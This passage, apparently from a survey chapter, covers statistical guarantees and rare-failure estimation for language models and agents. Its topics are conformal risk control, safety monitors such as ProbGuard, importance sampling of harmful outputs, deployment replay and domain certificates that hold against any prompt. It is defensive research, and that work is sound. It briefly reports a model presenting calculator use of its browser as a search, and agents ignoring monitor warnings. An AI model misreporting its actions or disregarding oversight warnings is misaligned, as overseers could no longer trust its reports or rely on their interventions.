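Smaller tails would need far more data. One of the other two bounds uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which required 23,000 days of records in the earlier cash buffer example. With 6,000 calibration prompts, it shifts every quantile by 1.75 percentage points. Because this shift is larger than 1%, the bound would assign the maximum toxicity to all of the worst 1%, and no useful threshold could pass.

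Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, limit CVaR with a guarantee of the average kind. They fix a reserve t, using separate data, and replace each loss L by

t + (L − t)₊/α,

where α is now the fraction of cases in the tail. This is the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise over t, so its average is never below the CVaR. It also never falls as the threshold rises, so the conformal rule applies to it unchanged. The cases must be exchangeable and the losses bounded.

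Dividing by α means that smaller tails require more data. Suppose one payment can lose €100,000 and the company wants a CVaR of at most €2,000 over the worst 1% of payments. With t = 0, the best choice here, the unknown next payment alone counts as €10 million (€100,000 divided by 0.01). The company therefore needs at least 4,999 past payments, none with a loss, before the filter may release a payment of that size.

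Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a battery that buys and sells electricity. A neural network forecasts prices for the next 24 hours, a planner decides when to charge and discharge, and λ scales the plan between zero and full size. They set ceilings of 2, 5 and 10 money units on CVaR over the worst 10%, 5% and 1% of cases, and the test results stayed within every ceiling. They set B to 100λ because no plan in their training and validation data had lost more than 100 at full size. CVaR limits are meant to control rare large losses, but a loss larger than B would void the guarantee.

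They also include the calibration in training. Half of each training batch sets λ, the other half measures performance, and the gradient accounts for how a change in the model would move λ. After training, fresh cases set the final λ. Compared with calibrating a finished model, this improved the battery's objective, which is mainly profit, by 7.2% to 22.6% on average.

The gain was larger in a medical task, where the model marks polyps in colon images and the limit applies to the share of polyp pixels it misses. With a limit of 1%, calibrating the model only after training made it mark up to 80% of healthy pixels as polyps. Including the calibration in training reduced these false alarms by 23–42% on average across the limits tested.

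### Adjusting the threshold after every case

These methods assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and adjusts the threshold as losses occur. After every round, the method computes t + (L − t)₊/α from the latest loss L, then lowers the threshold if the result is above the ceiling and raises it if the result is below. A second update keeps moving t towards the value that would have been best so far.

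They prove that the CVaR of the losses incurred over T rounds is at most the ceiling plus C/√T, where C is a constant. This holds even if an adversary chooses each loss after seeing the threshold. The losses must be bounded, the system must learn each loss before the next round, and a low enough threshold must bring the loss to its minimum, as abstaining does.

In a toxicity test with Llama 3.2-3B, the ceiling on CVaR, the average loss over the worst 15% of rounds, was 0.1. Realised CVaR stayed close to this ceiling even when the researchers made toxic answers more common over time. A fixed threshold, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, kept CVaR far below the ceiling and so rejected many more answers than necessary. In the second test, a portfolio was split between US shares and government bonds every day from 1991 to 2025, with a ceiling of 1% on the average loss over the worst 15% of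 days. CVaR stayed near the ceiling throughout and rose modestly in crises, including 2008.

The constant C grows quickly as the tail shrinks. For losses between 0 and 1, with the constants in the proof, the guaranteed excess falls below 0.1 only after more than 20,000 rounds for the worst 15%, and after more than 600 million for the worst 1%. The bound also applies to the record as a whole, so it does not limit the next loss. The payment agent's losses become known after a 90-day review, so the filter would screen 900,000 payments before its first correction.

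Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, also object that online methods of this kind bound only long-run averages. For a model that keeps training on its operator's data, they run a separate anytime-valid test for each candidate threshold, dividing δ among the tests. The system acts only at a threshold that has passed its test. Their bound on the error rate among the outputs it acts on holds at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ.

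### Sampling one prompt until the answer is clear

A threshold that is right on average across prompts can still release answers to prompts on which the model usually fails. For each prompt, Mohandas's chance-constrained inference samples answers, which a verifier marks as valid or invalid, until an anytime-valid bound shows whether the violation probability is within α. The system returns the next answer the model writes if the probability is within α, and abstains if it isn't or if the sampling budget runs out first.

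This doesn't require calibration data or exchangeable prompts, because it concerns only the model's answers to one prompt. The sampled answers must be independent, which rules out greedy decoding.

Mohandas gives a simple example of why filtering by confidence does not limit the error rate. Suppose a model invents facts in 10% of its answers and reports 90% confidence every time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the answers are right. But because every answer has the same score, any threshold accepts either all of them or none, so a filter that releases anything has an error rate of 10%. A conformal rule with an error limit below 10% would withhold every answer, provided it had enough calibration data to detect the errors.

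The experiment ran Llama 3.3 70B with α = 40%, δ = 5% and at most 40 samples per question. The system certified all the easy questions, after 9.3 samples on average, and half of the medium ones. It rejected all the hard questions, such as those about future events, after 6.1 samples on average. These averages are inconsistent with the published rule, which requires at least 17 valid answers to certify a question at 40% and at least seven invalid answers to reject it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the guarantee, and the 40% limit is very lenient.

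There is also a practical objection to returning an unchecked final answer, with a violation probability of up to α, when the verifier has just accepted several other answers to the same question. Returning one of those would be safer if the verifier is reliable, and if it isn't, the certificate is wrong too. The method makes more sense for a prompt that a company will use many times, when it can afford to run the verifier only during testing.

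### The least a filter must hold back

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, asks how much any filter has to abstain, whatever its method. Let μ be the *base risk*, the average loss if the filter released everything, and suppose that no loss exceeds 1. The target α is now the highest average loss permitted among released outputs. If the filter releases a share p of the outputs, these contribute at most αp to μ. The held outputs would have contributed at most 1 − p. Hence

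μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), so 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

If 20% of all decisions are wrong (μ = 20%) and at most 5% of released ones may be (α = 5%), the filter must abstain on at least 0.15/0.95, or 15.8%, of cases. Out of 1,000 payments with 200 wrong ones, a perfect filter holds 158 wrong payments and releases 842, of which 42, or 5.0%, are wrong. At 10,000 payments a day, people would have to review about 1,580, and their own mistakes would add to the errors the filter releases. If the score is unrelated to the errors, 20% of released payments are wrong at every threshold, and the filter can meet the 5% limit only by holding every payment.

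When an audit shows that no output can cause a loss greater than some M below 1, the floor rises to (μ − α)/(M − α), because holding back an output then removes at most M of loss.

When failures are rare, the minimum number of payments a filter must hold is small, but reaching that minimum is hard. Policy B fails on 0.05% of payments. A filter could reduce this to one in a million by holding only about five payments a day, but its score would have to pick out 499 of every 500 bad payments and no good ones.

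Kotte then tested when certification succeeds, using six open-weight models (3 to 72 billion parameters) on eight datasets. Depending on the dataset, the models extracted names from text, filled in structured records, answered factual questions or chose among given answers. Six scores, such as token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers, served as filters. The table shows results for some of the datasets, averaged over five of the models.

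| Dataset | Task | Base risk | Least abstention at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON-Extract | Structured records | 3.3% | 0% |
| MMLU-Humanities | Choosing an answer | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| CoNLL-2003 | Extracting names | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| NQ Open | Factual questions | 80.4% | 78.2% |

Kotte calls the method conformal risk control, but the guarantee is a high-probability one (δ = 10%) and applies only to released outputs. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of at most 20%, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51, a bound that also uses the variance of the losses certified 72, and a betting test certified 80. None of the certified combinations exceeded its target on the test data.

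The base risk mattered far more than the choice of bound. The betting test certified 72 of the 88 combinations whose losses varied little, but only eight of the other 628. Structured records passed without abstention, while NQ Open never passed. Even at a target of 40%, the best bound certified only 28% of the combinations for extracting names and 13% of those for factual questions. Larger models helped because they made fewer errors. Average base risk fell from 49% to 36% between the 3-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

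Agreement among repeated answers was the best score on seven of the eight datasets. Combining scores ranked outputs slightly better but did not certify anything that a single score hadn't. Kotte recommends measuring μ first, so that a team can see whether a target is realistic before calibrating anything. μ has to be measured on the data the system will face, because most thresholds failed when Kotte moved them to another dataset.

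### Agents, whose steps depend on one another

The steps of an agent's task are not exchangeable, because each action changes what the agent sees next. For example, an agent that saves the wrong bank account in its third step will use it in its tenth. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) therefore treats a complete run as one case. The method allows any dependence between steps within a run, as long as whole runs are exchangeable and loosening the threshold never lowers a run's loss.

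This makes data scarce, since a run of 50 steps counts as only one example. The condition on the threshold can also fail, because stopping an agent after it has cancelled an old order but before it has placed the new one may be worse than letting it finish. Recorded runs don't show what the agent would have done after the filter blocked an action, so the company has to calibrate on real or simulated runs with the filter switched on.

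Limits on single steps avoid some of these problems but guarantee less. *CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control to limit the rate of harmful actions among those executed by an agent that operates a phone. A rate of 1% per action still allows up to 20% of tasks with 20 actions to include a harmful one. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) identifies a similar gap between per-stage and overall limits in systems that pass difficult queries from a small model to larger ones. If each of three stages may release a wrong answer on up to 5% of all queries, the whole system may do so on up to 15%.

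### Predicting where a run is heading

A monitor can also predict from an agent's current situation whether the rest of the run will stay safe. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, ProbGuard, that learns to do this from recorded runs. An expert first lists safety-relevant yes-or-no conditions. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a *state*, and the expert marks some states as unsafe. ProbGuard then models the run as a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

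To estimate these probabilities, ProbGuard counts transitions. If the recorded runs visit state i nᵢ times and move from there to state j nᵢⱼ times, the estimate is

(nᵢⱼ + 1)/(nᵢ + kᵢ),

where kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i. The added 1 gives every possible transition a positive probability, even if no recorded run contains it.

The chain gives the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Suppose a payment agent encounters changed bank details that nobody has verified. At each step it stays in this state with probability 50%, pays a fraudster with probability 5% and resolves the matter with probability 45%. The probability h of eventually paying the fraudster satisfies h = 0.5h + 0.05, so h is 10%. If 2% of payments enter this state and the others are safe, the risk at the start of a payment is 0.2%. If the required safety probability θ is 95%, the monitor lets the payment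 begin and intervenes when the changed details appear. It can stop the agent, alert a person or add a warning to the agent's prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent that runs on GPT-4o-mini.

| Intervention | Required safety probability θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
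| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warning preserved most of the completed tasks. But the agent can ignore a warning, so 14.1% of runs were unsafe even though θ = 0.9 allows a predicted risk of only 10%. θ limits the predicted risk at which the monitor stays silent, while the actual rate of unsafe runs depends on how well the intervention works.

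ProbGuard warned of every violation in advance in a driving simulator whose software does not use a language model. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violations. The longest lead time was 38.66 seconds, at θ = 0.7, but at that setting ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

The formal guarantee is that, with enough recorded runs, the learned chain's safety probability differs from the true chain's by at most a chosen margin, except with probability δ. For a margin of 10 percentage points and δ = 5%, Wang and colleagues calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 runs. The driving scenarios need 185 to 1,016 runs under a weaker version of the guarantee, which omits the added 1. The experiments used 30 runs each, so their results are empirical and the guarantee does not cover them.

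The guarantee also assumes that the listed conditions capture everything relevant about the past. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of conditions. If a fraudster's success depends on an invoice's wording and no condition refers to that wording, more runs will not correct the estimate.

Transition counts are too coarse to estimate the probabilities of rare failures. If an unsafe transition never occurs in 1,000 visits to a state with three possible successors, the formula gives it a probability of 1/1,003, or about 0.1%. That is about 1,000 times too high if the true probability is one in a million. Without the added 1, the estimate is zero and the monitor gives no warning.

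## Estimating failure rates too small to observe directly

Testers can estimate a failure rate too small to observe directly, but the result depends on whether they vary the inputs, the randomly sampled outputs, or both. A test that repeats one input c and samples the outputs at random measures r(c), the probability that the system fails on that input. A test that varies the inputs but always takes the model's most probable output measures the share of inputs on which that output fails. To measure the failure rate users experience, a test must vary the inputs and sample the outputs at random.

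Most of the methods below estimate the failure rate, and the estimate can be too low by an unknown amount. A few prove an upper or lower bound on the true rate, with a known certificate error.

### Importance sampling

Suppose, on one invoice, the payment agent sends money to a wrong account with probability 0.00008 and pays twice with probability 0.00002. It therefore fails on average once in 10,000 runs, and a tester who runs it 500 times has a 95% chance of seeing no failure. *Importance sampling* samples runs from a modified agent that fails more often, then weights each failure to correct for the modification.

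Let p(x) be the original agent's probability of output x and q(x) the modified agent's, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

failure probability = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The last sum is an average over the modified agent's outputs, so the tester estimates it by sampling from that agent, adding up the weights p(x)/q(x) of the failures and dividing by the number of runs.

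| Failure | Original probability | Modified probability | Weight | Expected number in 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong account | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 50 |
| Paid twice | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 50 |

The expected total is 50 × 0.0008 + 50 × 0.0002 = 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001. The standard error is about 11% of that rate. Plain sampling would need about 860,000 runs for the same precision.

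With a language model, the tester can calculate the weights from the token probabilities. The ideal modified version would produce only failures, in proportion to their original probabilities. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single run would be enough to find it. Building this version requires already knowing the failure rate, so testers look for an approximation.

The estimate is right on average as long as the modified agent can produce every failure that the original can, but most individual estimates can still be far too low. Suppose the original agent has a third kind of failure, with probability 0.03%, which the modified agent produces in only 0.01% of runs. The true failure rate is now 0.04%. About 95% of tests with 500 runs contain no example of the third failure, and they give an estimate of about 0.01%, a quarter of the true rate. Nearly all the others contain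 one example, with a weight of 3, and give about 0.6%. These few high estimates bring the average up to the true rate.

Taking some runs from the original agent limits the weights, but a failure that the modified agent never produces can still appear only in those runs. If they make up half the total, showing that such a failure is rarer than one in a million takes six million runs, twice as many as plain testing. Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of runs needed to measure known kinds of failure, but not the number needed to rule out unknown ones.

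### How often one request draws a harmful answer

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate r(c) for a fixed request. Their method measures output randomness only, and it yields an estimate.

To show how much a single answer can miss, they first put 313 harmful requests to five models and had a classifier judge the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama's 1.6% on single answers but reached only 63.9% with 10,000, so one answer per request was not enough to tell which of the two was safer.

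Part of this rise may come from the judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. False alarms also limit how low a failure rate anyone can measure with a judge, whatever the sampling method.

The method uses modified versions of the models to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. Its estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times as many samples. This comparison is weakest at the lowest rates, where the method is most useful. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, the 10,000 plain samples behind each reference value contain only one harmful answer on average, so the reference value is very uncertain. The comparison also omits requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer. Some published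 estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm.

Another model then reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewordings changed the estimated rates by orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A low rate for one wording is therefore poor evidence that the rate will be low for the next user, who will probably phrase the request differently.

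The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor usually can't apply it to a commercial model.

### A lower bound from the tree of possible answers

Nazeri and colleagues also study output randomness for one prompt, but they prove a lower bound. They treat all possible answers as a tree that branches at each choice of next token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the path to it.

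If the judge labels a partial answer harmful, it must also label every continuation of it harmful. The search can then add that partial answer's whole probability to a running total and stop exploring the branch. For example, if the search finds one harmful partial answer with probability 2% × 5% = 0.1% and another, on a separate branch, with probability 0.5% × 4% = 0.02%, the model gives a harmful answer with probability at least 0.12%. Separate branches share no answers, so no answer is counted twice, and the total can only grow as the search continues.

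The certificate error is zero because the bound uses exact probabilities instead of random samples. A score based on the model's internal state guides the search towards branches that look harmful. If the score is poor, the search finds less and the bound is lower but still valid.

In the experiments, each search could generate 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling with the same budget never found a harmful answer, so its lower bound was always zero. The tree search reached bounds of up to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, though some were as low as 10⁻³⁴. The comparison somewhat favors the tree search, since 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 10 to 95 complete answers. In three of the four experiments, the judge only checked for words on a short list. The bounds also hold only for the chosen temperature and truncation, and most were far lower at low temperatures.

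A lower bound on the failure rate can show that an agent is unsafe, but not that it is safe. If the payment agent had a lower bound of 10⁻⁶ on some invoice, its failure rate on that invoice would exceed the limit of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹. A lower bound of zero would not show that the agent meets the limit, because the search may not have reached the harmful branches. For the prompt with the highest lower bound, plain sampling gave an upper bound of 10%, about 75,000 times the lower bound.

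To prove safety in the same way, the search would have to add up the probabilities of harmless answers until the total was close to 1. That would take far too many answers, since a 500-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 90% has a total probability of about 10⁻²³.

### Random inputs and rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, started this line of research with a problem small enough to check. They used models with one, two or four layers and drew the tokens of each input independently from a specified distribution. They then estimated how often the model's most probable next token would be a particular target token. Because they always took the most probable token, the only randomness was in the inputs.

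"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested several methods on target outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs provided the reference probabilities, but each method could run it only about 65,000 times. Two methods used importance sampling, which shifted the inputs towards those that made the target more likely. Another method extrapolated from the model's internal state by splitting the final internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and treating them as independent. It combined every first part with every second part, so n real runs gave n² artificial vectors.

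Importance sampling was more accurate, but it works only if the search finds inputs that produce the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled number. Finding an input that gives a chosen number is infeasible, but we can still estimate that number's probability by treating the outputs as random. Methods that extrapolate from internal states might one day estimate the probability of failures that no search can find.

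Kim and colleagues found that errors on school mathematics problems were concentrated on a few inputs, and they use that concentration to reduce the amount of testing needed. They begin with random variants of a problem and note which names and numbers appear in the failures. They then make those values more common, sample again and repeat. Finally, they use importance sampling to correct the failure estimate, which they report with a confidence interval. The estimate mainly reflects randomness in the inputs, because a majority vote over several answers removes most of the variation in outputs.

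For the most favourable combination of model and problem, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than plain sampling. It could also distinguish between models that a normal benchmark would rate as equal. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of variants and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%.

Kim and colleagues set out to measure "five-nines" reliability, which means 99.999% correct answers, or a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. The failure rates they measured were about 10 to 100 times higher. They left out model-problem pairs that had too few failures to measure, so they have not shown that the method works at five nines.

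### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Importance sampling needs a modified distribution that already produces failures. *Nested-event simulation* reaches them gradually. If F₁, F₂, …, F_m are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1}).

A probability of one in 10,000 can be written as the product of four probabilities of one in ten, each of which takes only a modest sample to estimate.

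Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this to language models with a method called RareTrap. One of the failures they study is an answer that runs to 20,000 tokens or more, which wastes computing power. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each answer.
2. Set a threshold that the longest 10% of answers exceed, and keep those 100 prompts.
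3. Make random changes to the surviving prompts, rejecting any change that brings the answer back below the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again. The changes follow a rule that preserves the original distribution among prompts above the threshold.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold would pass 20,000 tokens, then count the share of answers that reach 20,000.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the steps were as follows.

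| Answer length reached | Share of the previous group | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| 878 tokens | 10% | 10% |
| 1,719 tokens | 10% | 1% |
| 8,118 tokens | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20,000 tokens | 33.5% | 0.0335% |

This took 3,700 model runs. If the prompts at each level were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 17%. The true error is larger, because many prompts are variations on the same survivors. Plain sampling with 3,700 runs would find about one such answer on average, so its standard error would be about 90%.

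RareTrap needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. The ten open-weight models always gave their most probable output, so their results reflect only randomness in the inputs. The two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, sampled their outputs, so their results also include randomness in the outputs.

A random procedure assembles each prompt from 40 tokens of a small model's vocabulary, so the prompts are not what users write. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude. Switching to another model's vocabulary changed some estimates by nearly a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the rates as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as forecasts of how often users will see the behaviour. In four comparisons with plain sampling, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval. They could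 not check accuracy at much lower rates and make no claim about it.

The method also needs a severity score that rises as a failure approaches. Answer length is such a score, but policy B's losses are all-or-nothing, so a company would have to find a substitute, such as the probability the agent assigns to approving a fraudulent invoice. Even then, the simulation could miss failures that occur without the score rising first.

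### Judging the estimators

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply nested events to a model's internal state instead of its prompts. They test their method on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, so their estimates also concern randomness in the inputs. In their tests, importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest targets and returned an estimate of zero.

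The score that Wu and Hilton used to compare methods is infinite when the estimate is zero. The score is R − ln R − 1, where R is the true probability divided by the estimate, and lower is better. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite scores by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not have. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

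The best method depended on that choice. When both kinds of error were weighted about equally, nested events did best on two of the three models and tied with the artificial-pairs method on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the artificial-pairs method did best because it tends to overestimate rare probabilities. An auditor more worried about missing a danger than raising a false alarm would therefore prefer it. But this tendency was observed only in very small models and may not hold in larger ones.

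### Forecasting the worst input among many

A developer may also want to know how the risk will grow when the model receives many more inputs than the test contained. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) combines both sources of chance to forecast this. It first estimates r(c), the probability of a bad output, for each test query, then extrapolates from the highest values to a larger number of queries. The forecast has no proven error bound.

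The extrapolation relies on extreme-value theory. Jones and colleagues convert each probability r into a score ψ = −ln(−ln r), which rises with r. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls along a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

Setting the left-hand side to ln(1/n) gives the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Each tenfold increase in n therefore raises ψ by a constant amount, which means it divides −ln r by a constant factor.

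Suppose that one test query in 100 has a failure probability r of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Between these two thresholds, −ln r falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 3.07, so the worst of 10,000 queries should fail about 4.6% of the time. Another division gives about 13% for the worst of 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

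The method was tested mostly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. It used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones, up to 900 times as many. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

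Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from token probabilities. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The result is encouraging, but the test covered 10,000 queries in total, far fewer than a popular model receives in a day.

Angell and colleagues make a similar forecast with their importance-sampling estimates. If a fraction F of queries have a risk at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. They used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was easier than predicting risk in a real deployment, because almost every original request had rewordings in both groups.

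Both forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt, and that a small test may not include queries from far enough into the tail. The method could fail on Policy B even without an attacker. If all of the policy's errors come from one invoice in 2,000, most tests with 1,000 invoices would contain only zeros, leaving nothing to extrapolate from.

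### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to test a model on realistic inputs is to reuse real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation, which takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's last answer and has the new model write one instead. Another model then checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This varies inputs and outputs together, and the share of bad answers estimates the rate after release. The new model seems to treat the replayed conversations much like real ones, which it does not do with most artificial tests.

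OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of its GPT-5 series and compared its predictions with what happened after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. Their largest error involved a model using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

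Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which are the cases where a developer most needs a warning.

A company could replay last quarter's invoices before switching to a new payment agent, but the agent must not move real money during the test. Williams and colleagues faced the same problem with coding agents. They used another model to simulate the responses of the agents' tools and gave it the original code and records of past responses. A third model, shown a real run and a simulated one, was barely better than chance at telling which was real.

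Replay has the same statistical limits as plain sampling. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling again, by choosing risky conversations more often and correcting for it. This could lower the smallest failure rate that replay can measure, but it would not reveal failures that occur only in new uses of the model.

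### Certificates for a written distribution of prompts

Lumos (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a programming language for describing random prompts. Replay needs private data and gives an estimate, whereas Lumos gives a proved bound for a distribution that the tester specifies. A program might place a barrier on a road with a certain probability, set the weather, render the scene and ask a model whether the car needs to stop. Because the program samples every prompt independently from the same distribution, the tester can use the number of correct answers to compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the model's true accuracy on that distribution.

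In one driving test, Qwen2-VL-7B had to say whether a right turn was possible when the road was clear. From 200 scenes, Chaudhary and colleagues certified with 95% confidence that the model answers correctly 78% to 88% of the time in clear weather. In heavy rain, the interval was 3% to 10%. The model always gave its most probable answer, so these bounds reflect randomness in the inputs.

Lumos can also account for randomness in both the prompts and the model's outputs. In a privacy test, Chaudhary and colleagues combined random prompts with a separate tool that bounds the probability of a bad output for each prompt. They certified with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) reveals private email information at least 24% of the time on a set of adversarial prompts.

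These certificates are most useful for common failures. If all 200 scenes had produced correct answers, the interval would still have included failure rates as high as 1.8%. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million would take millions of prompts, as it would with any plain test. A company could write a program to generate that many invoices, but the certificate would apply only to the kinds of invoices its programmers had described. An invoice format they had never thought of would never appear in the test, however often it arrived in practice.

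## Guarantees that hold for any input to a generative model

A guarantee that holds for every possible input is a robust constraint whose uncertainty set contains every text that a user or an attacker could send. It therefore covers inputs that nobody anticipated, such as a new invoice format. It also requires no distribution over inputs, so it still holds when the mix of inputs changes.

Useful properties that hold for every input are hard to find. An attacker can make almost any text likely, for instance by asking the model to repeat it. For an ordinary language model, no upper limit below 100% on a text's probability is known to hold for every prompt.

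### Comparing the model with a narrow one

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, derive a lower ceiling for chatbots that should stay on one topic, such as health advice. Write M(y | x) for the probability that the whole system answers prompt x with text y. An *atomic certificate* for y is a number c(y) such that

M(y | x) ≤ c(y) for every prompt x.

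A *domain certificate* is a single ceiling c that holds for every text in a set F of forbidden texts:

M(y | x) ≤ c for every prompt x and every y in F.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. L is a capable general model. The guide, G, is a much smaller model trained from scratch on texts about the permitted topic only. G gives each answer a probability without seeing the prompt, so no prompt can influence that probability. The system answers in three steps:

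1. L draws an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The system releases y if L(y | x) ≤ rᴺ G(y), where r is the factor per token by which L's probability may exceed G's.
3. Otherwise L draws again, up to T times in all, after which the system abstains.

The bound follows from considering a single draw. If y passes the test, L draws it with probability at most rᴺ G(y). If y fails the test, the system never releases it. Either way, a single draw releases y with probability at most rᴺ G(y), which doesn't depend on x. Adding up the T draws gives

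M(y | x) ≤ T rᴺ G(y) for every prompt x.

If an attacker finds a prompt that makes L almost certain to write a forbidden text, the text still fails the test, because L's probability for it is then too far above G's.

Suppose r is 30 and T is 1. If G gives the tokens of an off-topic answer an average probability of one in 1,000 (a geometric mean), the ceiling is multiplied by 0.03 with each token. It is about 10⁻⁷⁶ for a 50-token answer and 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a three-token answer. If G gives the tokens of an on-topic answer an average probability of 10%, the ceiling is above 1, so it does not restrict that answer.

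### What the certificate costs

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set r so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts. At that setting, 95% of the off-topic texts in each test had a ceiling below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. For the median off-topic text, the ceiling was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that L gave that text under an ordinary prompt.

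A domain certificate reduces performance more, because the forbidden text with the loosest bound determines r. A ceiling of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic text in the medical test meant rejecting 15% of valid answers. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical questions, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. When only correct answers that the filter would release counted, the score fell to 66.7% with a ceiling of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with a ceiling of 10⁻¹⁰, a loss of about a third of the correct answers.

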